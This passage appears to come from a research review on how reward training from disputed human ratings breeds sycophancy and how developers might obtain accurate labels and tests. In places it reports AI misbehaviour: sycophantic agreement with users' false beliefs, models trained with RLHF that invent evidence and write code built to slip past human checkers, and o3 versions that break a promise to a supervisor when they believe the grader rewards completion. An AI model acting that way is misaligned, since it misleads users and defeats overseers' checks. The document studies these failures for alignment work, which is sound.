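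Averaging log odds can favor a different kind of answer than counting wins. If raters choose agreement over correction 60% of the time on nine pairs and 1% of the time on a tenth, agreement wins 54% of choices overall. But correction gets the higher mean reward, because the strong rejection of agreement on the tenth pair makes its average log odds negative.

This bias favours whatever the user seems to believe, so it can reward agreement with both sides of a dispute. If one user blames sugar for a child's behaviour and another insists that sugar is harmless, raters can prefer the supportive answer in each conversation. Hiring equal numbers of raters from both camps would cancel a lean towards either side, but it doesn't cancel this bias, because raters in both camps may be rewarding support for the person asking.

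Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions, so these models discouraged sycophancy more often than they encouraged it.

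The measurement also predicted the effect of optimisation. Best-of-N selection made the model more sycophantic on questions where agreement had the higher mean reward, and less sycophantic where correction did. The instructions used to produce the 128 answers may have made them unlike ordinary ones, but the model wrote its answers for this second test without those instructions, so the result still supports the theory.

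The reason raters would favour agreement is less certain. Earlier research found that people prefer answers that match a user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may find agreement kinder, or they may share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, because they are then judging whether to reward agreement with themselves.

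They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers when the user's belief is false. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is

(1/β) × ln(average exp(β × reward) for agreeing answers / average exp(β × reward) for the others)

or zero if that is negative. In the example where agreement always scores 0.5 higher, the penalty is 0.5 and the rate of agreement returns to 30%. They prove that, of all ways to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level, this one changes the trained model least. They have not yet trained a model with it, though earlier work found that a simpler penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

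The penalty requires reliably detecting when the model agrees with a user, which is difficult when the user only hints at a belief. It also applies only to false beliefs, so the developer must know which beliefs are false. That is manageable for arithmetic, but on a disputed fact the developer faces the same question that the raters couldn't settle. Penalising all agreement instead would discourage the model from confirming what users get right.

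### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

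Changing the mix of reward signals can reverse the direction of training. Suppose, as an invented example, that answers correcting the user score 0.5 higher than agreeing answers on the main signal, but 1 lower on the thumbs signal. Correcting the user earns more reward as long as the thumbs signal makes up less than a third of the total weight. Above a third, agreeing earns more. Training amplifies whichever kind of answer earns more reward.

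OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because the users had responded well. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions on Sunday in response to what it had seen, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

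The episode fits the conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when people rate answers to their own questions, as they did here. It doesn't confirm the conjecture, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a test that separated their effects. The company's account is also mostly about emotional support and flattery, with little on factual errors.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it may do less about false beliefs, because someone who never learns of a mistake has no reason to become dissatisfied. Science Media Centre Spain's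 *AI chatbots reinforce users’ misconceptions by agreeing with them too readily* describes a study in which chatbots' agreement made people more confident even when they were wrong, and people still preferred and trusted the chatbots that agreed with them.

### How often current models give way

Sycophancy is still common in late 2026, though its measured rate depends heavily on the test. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, asked models multiple-choice questions and had the user suggest a different answer. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 21%. On half the questions, the model had started out wrong and the user's suggestion was correct, so these rates don't measure sycophancy alone.

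Opus 5 was also harder to correct. When the same suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time and Opus 5 only 27%. Instructions not to defer to users made models less likely to adopt suggestions from both users and trustworthy sources. A developer who measured only how often a model agreed with users could therefore mistake a model that rarely changes its answers for an accurate one.

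Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that sycophancy is mostly a fault in how models weigh new information and only partly an attempt to win approval. Users' false claims had about the same effect whether models were told that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. But models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

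This doesn't rule out reward training as a cause. A model that has learned to agree may keep doing so when nobody is there to approve. Models in both conditions were also told that only factual correctness would count towards their score, which may have hidden some of the effect an audience has in ordinary conversations.

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published tests of how 15 models respond when users dispute climate science. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* reports that the models answered about 90% of straightforward questions correctly, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users kept objecting, and every model eventually endorsed something false.

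Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* quotes the report's finding that models pivoted at the first mild disagreement "eight times out of 10". IBTimes UK takes this to mean that when a model did give way, it usually did so at the first objection. That reading fits better, because accuracy would have fallen much further if models had changed eight in ten of all their answers.

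Small changes in wording can also shift the results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier findings that asking "are you sure?" made ten models change 46% of their answers on average, and that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of asserting something. Percentages from different tests are therefore a poor basis for ranking models.

### Persuading raters who can't check

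A model can also earn approval by making a wrong answer harder to catch, even when the answer doesn't match what anyone already believed. The best-known demonstration is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which used models that are small and old by current standards.

In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Human judges had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right, too little time to read the whole passage carefully. In the other task, a model wrote a program and the judges had ten minutes to check it. The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF, using answers they could check independently.

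RLHF made the judges approve more answers but barely made the answers more correct. On questions the models got wrong both before and after training, the judges' approval rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in the reading task, from 41.0% to 65.1%, and by 18.3 points in programming. The judges were often confident that these wrong answers were correct.

The trained models had found ways around how the judges checked answers. In the reading task, they selected or invented supporting evidence and built consistent arguments for wrong answers. In the programming task, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study. The models learned to write code that passed simple tests and avoided the errors people usually look for, but failed on harder cases and was more difficult to read.

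Wen and colleagues did not intend any of this. They also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on their own models.

The time limits probably made the judges easier to mislead, and for a much more capable model, giving the right answer might be easier than misleading them. But many paid raters work under similar conditions, and disputed facts often take longer to check than a passage or a short program.

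### Siding with the grader

The models that misled judges could have done so without any idea of who was judging them. A more capable model could work out what its grader rewards and aim for that directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that did not include safety training.

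The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. The first copy should be the more honest of the two if the model follows its developers' preferences, and the less honest if it follows the grader's.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The difference between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what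 it thought would earn reward.

The tendency also grew on average across 14 coding tests in which the grader and another authority preferred different but harmless coding styles. A companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives a simpler example. A user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, and it answered 4 when a stray note in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers.

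These experiments used automated graders, and none concerned a disputed fact. They also show the effects of o3's training before any safety training, so they don't measure how released models behave. But the same strategy could also earn reward from human raters. A model that could tell which camp was rating it could earn the most reward by giving A to the 60 and B to the 40. Each group would approve, and adding raters from either camp would only reinforce this behavior.

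## When a model can become more accurate than its human labels

Some models become more accurate than the raters who trained them. This can happen because the raters' scattered mistakes cancel out, because the model draws on knowledge from pretraining, or because it finds a set of labels that are consistent with each other. Each of these can fail when many raters share a false belief. A model that gives each camp the answer it wants is no more accurate than its raters.

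### Averaging out scattered mistakes

Chess is a convenient test because players have ratings that measure their skill. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models only to predict how records of online chess games continue. They trained one model on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The 1000 and 1300 models both played at a rating of around 1500, better than any player in their training data. The 1500 model did not surpass the players it was trained on.

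The improvement depended on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable option. In its usual form, the chance of each option is proportional to

(learned probability)^(1/temperature)

At a temperature of 1, the model picks each option with the probability it has learned for that option. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable one. Suppose that in some position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among six worse moves, at 10% each. A model that imitates these players at a temperature of 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. Near 0, the model finds the best move nearly every time, because low temperature works like a vote among the players in which the most common choice wins.

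Zhang and colleagues prove that without this step, a perfect imitator can't beat its best teacher when all the teachers are equally likely to have supplied each example, because its expected score is the average of theirs. At a low temperature, it can beat them all if their most common choice is better than the best teacher's play. In the experiment, lowering the temperature helped mostly by preventing occasional blunders. It raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some positions.

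The 1500 model probably failed because its players' mistakes were less varied. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of higher-rated players. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated one who makes random slips, but that the difference between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players isn't just random slips. They also caution that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

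On the question that splits 100 raters 60–40, a model that had learned to give the false answer, A, 60% of the time would give it 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. Training with β = 10 had the same effect in the last section.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on factual knowledge. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could have learned them beforehand, and created simulated experts who each got a set share of the facts right. Where an expert was wrong, the researchers replaced the correct answer with a random person or place of the right type. A model trained on the writing of 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0.

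Such a large gain is possible only when there are many ways to be wrong. If 20 of 100 people give the right birthplace and the other 80 name dozens of different towns, the right answer is still the most common. On a yes-or-no question, the 80 would all give the same wrong answer. Raters who compare two answers also have only two options, so those who choose wrongly on a given question all make the same mistake.

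Abreu and colleagues describe another way for a model to become more accurate than the experts, which works even when non-experts share a misconception. If people write mostly about what they know, the training text contains more correct statements than a poll would. In their experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about their own subjects. For two experts, the mathematical condition is that the expert more likely to write about a question must also, on average, answer it better.

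Suppose the 40 raters who know that B is true each comment on the question twice, while the other 60 each comment once in favor of A. B then gets 80 of the 140 comments, or 57%, and becomes the more common answer. A developer who assigns everyone the same questions loses the benefit of knowledgeable raters commenting more often, but could recover some of it by letting raters skip questions they know little about. That is risky on political subjects, where the people most eager to answer may be the most partisan, as on Community Notes.

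A model can also combine facts when no single expert knows all of them. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required one fact from each of two experts' subjects. A model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly. This could help with a dispute in which one person knows what a trial found and another knows why its design was flawed. It doesn't help if both people have learned the same false fact.

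### Using what the model already knows

Raters may not need to teach a model the facts if it learned them in pretraining. Their labels may only need to show it which task to perform. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by having small AI models stand in for human raters:

1. *Make a weak supervisor.* Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples, mistakes included.
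2. *Train a strong student.* Train a larger model on the small model's labels.
3. *Find the ceiling.* Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

They then measured how much of the possible improvement the student achieved:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. This rose to nearly 80% when training also encouraged confident predictions, which made it easier for GPT-4 to depart from its supervisor's labels.

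The results were much worse for reward models that predict which of ChatGPT's answers people prefer, the task closest to RLHF. Burns and colleagues also warn that human mistakes may be easier to imitate than a small model's. A language model has read huge amounts of human writing, so it may already be able to predict how a person with a particular misconception would answer. The models they trained on GPT-2's labels had probably learned much less about GPT-2's mistakes.

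A student model can become more accurate than the teacher that labels its training data if the two know different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines whether this complementary knowledge could explain how a student that is right 60% of the time reaches 75% by learning from a teacher that is right 70% of the time. The teacher's labels show the student what the task is and correct some of its mistakes, while the student's own knowledge helps it avoid some of the teacher's mistakes.

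Too much training can remove that advantage. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that

teacher's error − C√D ≤ student's error ≤ teacher's error + C√D

where D measures how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's and C is a constant. The student can be much better than the teacher only if D is large, but training on the teacher's labels makes D smaller. If D reaches zero, the student has exactly the teacher's error. A similar result holds for calibration, so a student that closely copies an overconfident teacher becomes overconfident too.

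### Which errors a student inherits

A student model's accuracy depends on what kind of errors its supervisors make, as well as how large those errors are. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies simple students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels. These students inherit the supervisors' errors that they can represent and filter out the rest. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations. The student's error is 3 if it can't represent the largest part of the supervisors' error, and 6 if it can.

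*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) similarly concludes that a student copies its teacher's error on whatever it learns well and reduces the error elsewhere, but that what the teacher cannot see can still limit how good the student becomes.

A large language model can represent almost any belief that people have written about, so nothing built into it prevents it from learning popular misconceptions, such as the claim that sugar makes children hyperactive. It can also easily represent a political camp's whole outlook.

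Comparing raters doesn't reveal a mistake they all make. Suppose three raters estimate that a policing scheme cut burglary by 12%, 14% and 16%. They are off by −2, 0 and 2 points if the true figure is 14%, and by 8, 10 and 12 points if it is 4%. The differences between the raters are the same in both cases. Li and Cai prove that even with unlimited examples, a developer without correct labels may be unable to tell which supervisor to trust more.

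A small number of anchor questions, whose answers are known, can supply the missing information. Li and Cai show that a developer choosing how to weight the supervisors has to estimate at most one fewer unknown quantity than there are supervisors, however complex the student is. If the 100 raters really act as two camps, the developer has to estimate only one quantity. The result covers only linear students, but it suggests that known answers are much more useful than additional disputed labels.

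Mistakes can also come from relying on a misleading clue. In a standard example, a model learns to recognise cows partly by the grass behind them and then struggles with a cow in a desert. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied teachers that rely on such clues. Their theory predicts that the student will beat the teacher, given enough labels, if untypical cases are as common in the student's data as in the teacher's. If the proportions of untypical cases differ, the gain shrinks, and the student may fail to beat the teacher even with unlimited labels.

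A developer could have this problem after fitting a reward model mainly to everyday questions and then using it to label political ones. A confident tone might be a sign of accuracy in cooking advice but not in claims about immigration. Liu and colleagues improved results on image tasks by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about. That remedy could backfire for disputed facts, since a model may be very confident about a false belief that appeared thousands of times in its training data.

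*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) argues that when the pretrained model and the new labels are both biased, mixing the two generally won't lead to the truth, no matter how much data is added. For the 60–40 question, a student has a good chance of answering B if it learned B firmly in pretraining and the developer trains it lightly. If the web also favours A, it probably won't answer B.

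### Finding labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, left human labels out of training altogether. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label a set of examples so that each label is easy to predict from the others. Its score for a set of labels is

score = α × Σ ln P(label | its example and all the other labels) − number of contradictions

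The first part is high when the labels seem to follow a single idea that the model understands, such as "this solution is correct". The second part penalises obvious conflicts, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as true. The constant α, usually 50 to begin with, sets the balance between the two parts. Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

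1. *Start.* Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. *Add a label.* Pick another example and have the model label it, using the existing labels as a guide.
3. *Fix conflicts.* If two labels contradict each other, try the consistent combinations and keep the one that scores best.
4. *Accept or reject.* Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

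The search can revisit earlier examples, which allows it to correct a bad start. Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3 models on the finished labels:

| Task | Accuracy after training on ICM's labels | Accuracy after training on other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) |
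| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (answer key) |

People were right only about 60% of the time on the blog posts, so ICM brought out an ability that human labels would have obscured. The TruthfulQA result, the most relevant here, suggests that the true answers were more consistent with each other, as measured with the model, than the popular false ones were. But many web pages debunk these misconceptions, and Wen and colleagues couldn't rule out that the benchmark was in Llama's training text.

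ICM outperformed human labels on Alpaca. Only one person had labeled each pair of answers in the human training data, while the researchers scored every model against the majority of four people's labels. So ICM was better than a single person's labels at predicting what a small panel would prefer. It could have done this by avoiding individual quirks, and the test can't show whether it would do better than people when most of them are wrong.

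The researchers also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. Those scores came from another reward model, so they don't measure accuracy directly.

The method finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues defined a good poem as one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the poems would suggest that rule. That test was artificial, but a more serious problem arises when a concept prominent in the model differs from the one the developer wants.

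Suppose a developer uses ICM to label four claims about vaccines as true or false, and two sets of labels contain no contradictions. One set follows the evidence, and the model can predict each label from the others with 80% confidence. The other follows a political camp's beliefs, which the model has seen together so often that it can predict each label with 90% confidence. With α at 50, the evidence-based labels score 50 × 4 × ln 0.8, or about −45. The camp's labels score 50 × 4 × ln 0.9, or about −21, so ICM chooses them.

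### When political leaning is easier to find than truth

Something like this happened in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), which tested several methods for getting truthful labels from a model without human labels for the task. The tests used statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. The two labels were unrelated in the dataset, so a method that sorted statements by leaning would get their accuracy right only about half the time.

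Some of the methods repeatedly fed a model's own labels back to it as examples. Others searched the model's internal activity for a pattern that separated true claims from false ones. When the researchers asked which statements were left-wing, all the methods tracked political leaning, as they should have. But when the researchers asked which were factually correct, nearly all of them still tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy. The only exceptions were methods that combined many patterns of internal activity.

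More noticeable distractions seemed to affect accuracy more. In a test with maths problems, Canavan and colleagues added a line in which a professor endorsed one of two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Adding unusual punctuation to one solution mostly changed accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense mostly by less than two.

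The methods also failed to identify questions without a factual answer. On a mixture of maths solutions and political value statements, they were about as confident about the value statements as about the maths. A developer who used confidence to pick out the factual questions would therefore include many value judgements.

These experiments have important limits. The political test used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and didn't let it reason before answering. Instead of ICM, the researchers tested a method that uses less compute and that earlier work had found to produce similarly accurate labels. A stronger model that could look up evidence might separate truth from politics much better. Still, Canavan and colleagues point out that the failure would go unnoticed in real use. Without an answer key, a developer would see only a consistent set of labels.

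### How a false belief survives as a system

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) provides more direct evidence on whether models filter out consistent errors. Krestnikov trained language models from scratch on maths problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some training sets the wrong solutions contained random errors, while in others the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule. Because correct and wrong solutions were equally common, a model that only reproduced its training data would have no preference for either.

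Measuring a preference is harder than it looks. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong solutions. A model with no preference gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%. If a researcher compares the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time, it wins every comparison ten to one, which looks like a strong preference for truth. Krestnikov therefore counted all the wrong solutions together:

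share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all wrong solutions)

A share of 50% means no preference.

| Model size (parameters) | Correct share against random errors | Correct share against a consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models only modestly preferred correct solutions to random errors. The same model looked far better under the older method of comparing pairs, where it favoured the correct solution 87.4% of the time. Small models give some probability to wrong solutions they have never seen, which lowers the measured share, so their low figures don't mean that they preferred errors.

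Models of every size showed no preference for true solutions over those that followed the main false rules. The shares are slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the largest model's share was 49.3%. In a test on Wikipedia text, models also did not favour the original over a version that consistently replaced France with Japan and Paris with Tokyo.

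The pattern held in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct share was about 55–57% against random errors and about 50% against a consistent rule. It fell to 43–45% when one digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, so that a model could learn to predict the error. Even then, the correct solution was more probable than the particular wrong answer the rule produced. The experiment can't show whether the models moved towards the false system or just became less sure of the correct solution.

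Krestnikov has withdrawn an earlier explanation that models prefer truth because it is easier to compress, meaning that one correct rule takes less information to store than many separate errors. Two experiments had seemed to support this explanation. In one, going from one false rule to two raised the pairwise test result from 47% to 79%, but the correct share stayed at about 48%. In the other, the preference for truth seemed larger when the false rules took more information to store, but this trend disappeared once all possible wrong answers were counted.

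That second experiment also produced an exception to the main finding. Its simplest false rule added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the other steps correct. Although this rule was perfectly consistent, the largest model gave correct solutions a 55.6% share against it. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, so it is still unclear which consistent errors a model will filter out.

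The model also favored a false rule when most solutions followed it. It preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. When there were instead four solutions with random errors for every correct one, the largest model still gave the correct solution 36% of the probability, well above its 20% share of the training data.

None of these models learned from raters, and they started with no other knowledge that could show the rule was false. A large language model, by contrast, is trained on biology textbooks as well as claims about vaccines, and may detect that they conflict. But the results still help explain why the methods in this section succeed in some cases and fail in others. Suppose the majority of raters is wrong on 200 of 1,000 questions. If the 200 have nothing in common, a model may learn the pattern behind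 the other 800 and use it to answer some of the 200 correctly. If all 200 concern one subject on which a large camp holds a false theory, the model can fit every label by learning to follow the camp on that subject and the evidence everywhere else. It can then apply the camp's theory to questions that no rater has seen.

### Rewards that don't depend on what raters believe

A developer can keep a model from learning raters' beliefs by rewarding answers that pass an independent check, which is possible in much of mathematics and coding. Suppose the check gives B, the true answer, a reward of 1 and A a reward of 0, regardless of the 60 raters who prefer A. According to the formula in the last section, a model that starts out giving B 10% of the time would give it 94% of the time after training at β = 5.

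The check must measure what the developer cares about, though. The models in the last section that learned to pass a few simple tests still wrote programs that failed harder ones. Wen and colleagues also note that such checks aren't available for most tasks.

Checking sources extends the idea to more factual questions. A grader can open a cited page and reward the model only if the page supports its claim. The fact-checking studies described earlier found that raters mostly agree on whether a claim is supported when they work from the same documents, so this check replaces a heated question with a much easier one. It would also catch invented quotations and nonexistent studies.

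A claim can match its source and still be false. Suppose sugar has no effect on behaviour, and researchers run 23 trials that each have a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 69%. A model could cite a false positive accurately, pass the source check and still give the wrong answer. The developer would have to reward the model for representing all the relevant trials, which again raises the question of who weighs the evidence.

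How much of a dispute a check can settle depends on the question:

| Question | What a developer can check | What can still be disputed |
|---|---|---|
| How many votes did a candidate receive? | The official count | Whether the count was honest |
| Does sugar make children hyperactive? | Whether the trials exist and what they found | Which trials to trust and which children they apply to |
| Will unemployment exceed 5% next year? | The official figure, once it appears | Very little, if the question names the figure in advance |
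| Did a tax reform speed up growth? | Growth before and after the reform | What growth would have been without it |
| Did officials know about a danger in advance? | Surviving records and testimony | What missing records would have shown |

Forecasts such as the one about unemployment are useful for both testing and training models, as the next section explains. For the last two questions, the missing evidence may never appear. A check can still catch a model that misquotes the growth figures, but it can't show which answer to reward.

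Training a model on checkable questions may not make it more truthful on others. Canavan and colleagues tested a simple version of this by training a truth detector on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the detector was good at a very different task, telling malicious computer commands from safe ones. But with the smaller model, on the PolitiFact statements, it too followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. Rewarding a large model for thousands of correct answers might carry over better. To find out, a developer would have to test the model on political questions with known answers, because a model could score well in mathematics and still follow political leaning on those questions.

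## Testing accuracy when the answer key is disputed

Before releasing a model trained on disputed judgements, a developer has to test whether its answers are true, which requires an answer key. If the people who write the key share the raters' false beliefs, a model that learned those beliefs will score well.

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and its key is wrong on 15 of them. One model has learned to answer exactly as the key's writers would. It scores 100, although only 85 of its answers are true. A second model gives 95 true answers, including all 15 that the key gets wrong, and scores only 80. A developer using this key would conclude that the first model is much more accurate. If the 15 mistakes all favour one camp, the developer would also conclude that the second model is biased towards the other camp.

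### A test that both camps can check

A developer can't guarantee a correct key, but can make its errors easier to find and stop one camp from writing it alone:

1. *Trace every answer to a primary source.* The key cites a trial's results, an official table or a full transcript, with the date and the passage that decides the answer. A newspaper's summary or a fact-checker's verdict would add someone else's judgement.
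2. *Have opposed reviewers agree on the question.* A reviewer from each camp approves the exact wording. Both also commit to what evidence would decide the answer, before anyone looks it up or sees a model's reply.
3. *Ask as different users.* The tester puts each question with no background, then as a user who mentions belonging to one camp, then as a user from the other.
4. *Score confidence.* The model gives a probability, so that a confident mistake costs more than a hedged one.
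5. *Add questions that events will settle.* Nobody can write a biased answer to a question whose answer does not exist yet.

The reviewers might agree to test the claim about sugar by asking whether children in blinded trials behaved more hyperactively in the hours after eating sugar than after eating a substitute, with a pooled analysis of all such trials deciding the answer. Someone who blames sugar could accept that wording and still think the trials missed something. To reach agreement, the reviewers have to settle for a narrower question than the one parents ask. They will reject some questions altogether, and the developer should publish how many, because a model's score on the rest is a poor guide to its accuracy on the most disputed ones.

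Opposed reviewers can still share a mistake, as people in both parties do about sugar, so the second step doesn't replace the first. A traceable source can also be wrong. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions over two weeks in February, with each question based on a BBC report from the same day. The chatbots were right 89–91% of the time in five of the six regional services and 79% in Hindi. In Hindi they often relied on English-language pages that gave different details from the BBC's Hindi report. The answer key counts those answers as errors even if the English-language pages were right.

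In the same study, accuracy depended heavily on the form of the question. The best chatbots scored over 90% when they chose from five options. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options in a one-day comparison, accuracy fell by 11–13% for the best systems and by 16–17% on average. When the researchers added a false detail to the question, chatbots that had scored 88–96% on well-formed questions dropped to between 19% and 70%. Users often misremember details, so a test made only of well-formed questions will overstate how accurate a model is in use.

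*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) provides evidence for varying the asker. The researchers asked six models the 500 questions from American opinion surveys that most divided the parties. With no information about the asker, the models answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 70–77% of the questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. In a follow-up on 30 questions, the researchers asked the models what an asker with no stated identity wanted to hear, and the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time.

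The models may have treated "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" partly as a request for a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift, but they doubt that it explains all of it, because the models that started furthest left shifted right the most. This is weak evidence, since a model that starts further left has to shift more to reach the same position.

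A model can adapt its answers to the user on matters of opinion without saying anything false, but its answer to a factual question should not depend on who is asking. A model that is right 90% of the time for users in one camp and 60% for users in the other averages 75%, which hides the failure. Testers should therefore report accuracy separately for each group of users.

### Scoring a confident answer and a hedged one

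For a single claim, the Brier score used in the COVID-19 debate study is

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. Suppose two models each make many claims and 70% of each model's claims are true. One always gives 95% confidence and the other 70%:

| Stated confidence | Score when the claim is true | Score when it is false | Average score |
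|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

Marking answers right or wrong would give both models 70%. The Brier score ranks the confident model below one that always assigns a probability of 50%, which would average 0.25.

If claims like these are true with probability q and the model states p, its average score works out as

q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part depends on how uncertain the claims are given what the model knows. The second part is the penalty for stating the wrong confidence, and it is zero only when p equals q. A model therefore can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence.

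Right-or-wrong marking encourages guessing, because a guess might earn a point and declining to answer never does. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) reports that OpenAI researchers blame such tests for encouraging models to make things up. In its 2025 audit, the news-rating company NewsGuard found that chatbots that had often declined to answer a year earlier now answered every prompt, and 35% of their answers were wrong. Squared-error scoring discourages confident guessing. If a tester treats declining as a probability of 50%, the penalty is 0.25, while guessing at 95% confidence on a question where the model has an even chance of being right brings an average penalty of 0.45.

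None of this fixes a wrong answer key. In the running example B is true, but the 60 raters wrote a key that marks A as correct. A model that gives B a probability of 95% then gets a penalty of 0.9025, the same as if it had given a false answer 95%. A model that gives A 95% scores almost perfectly. Scoring confidence makes a wrong key more damaging, so work on the key has to come first.

### Whether training for truth shifts a model to the left

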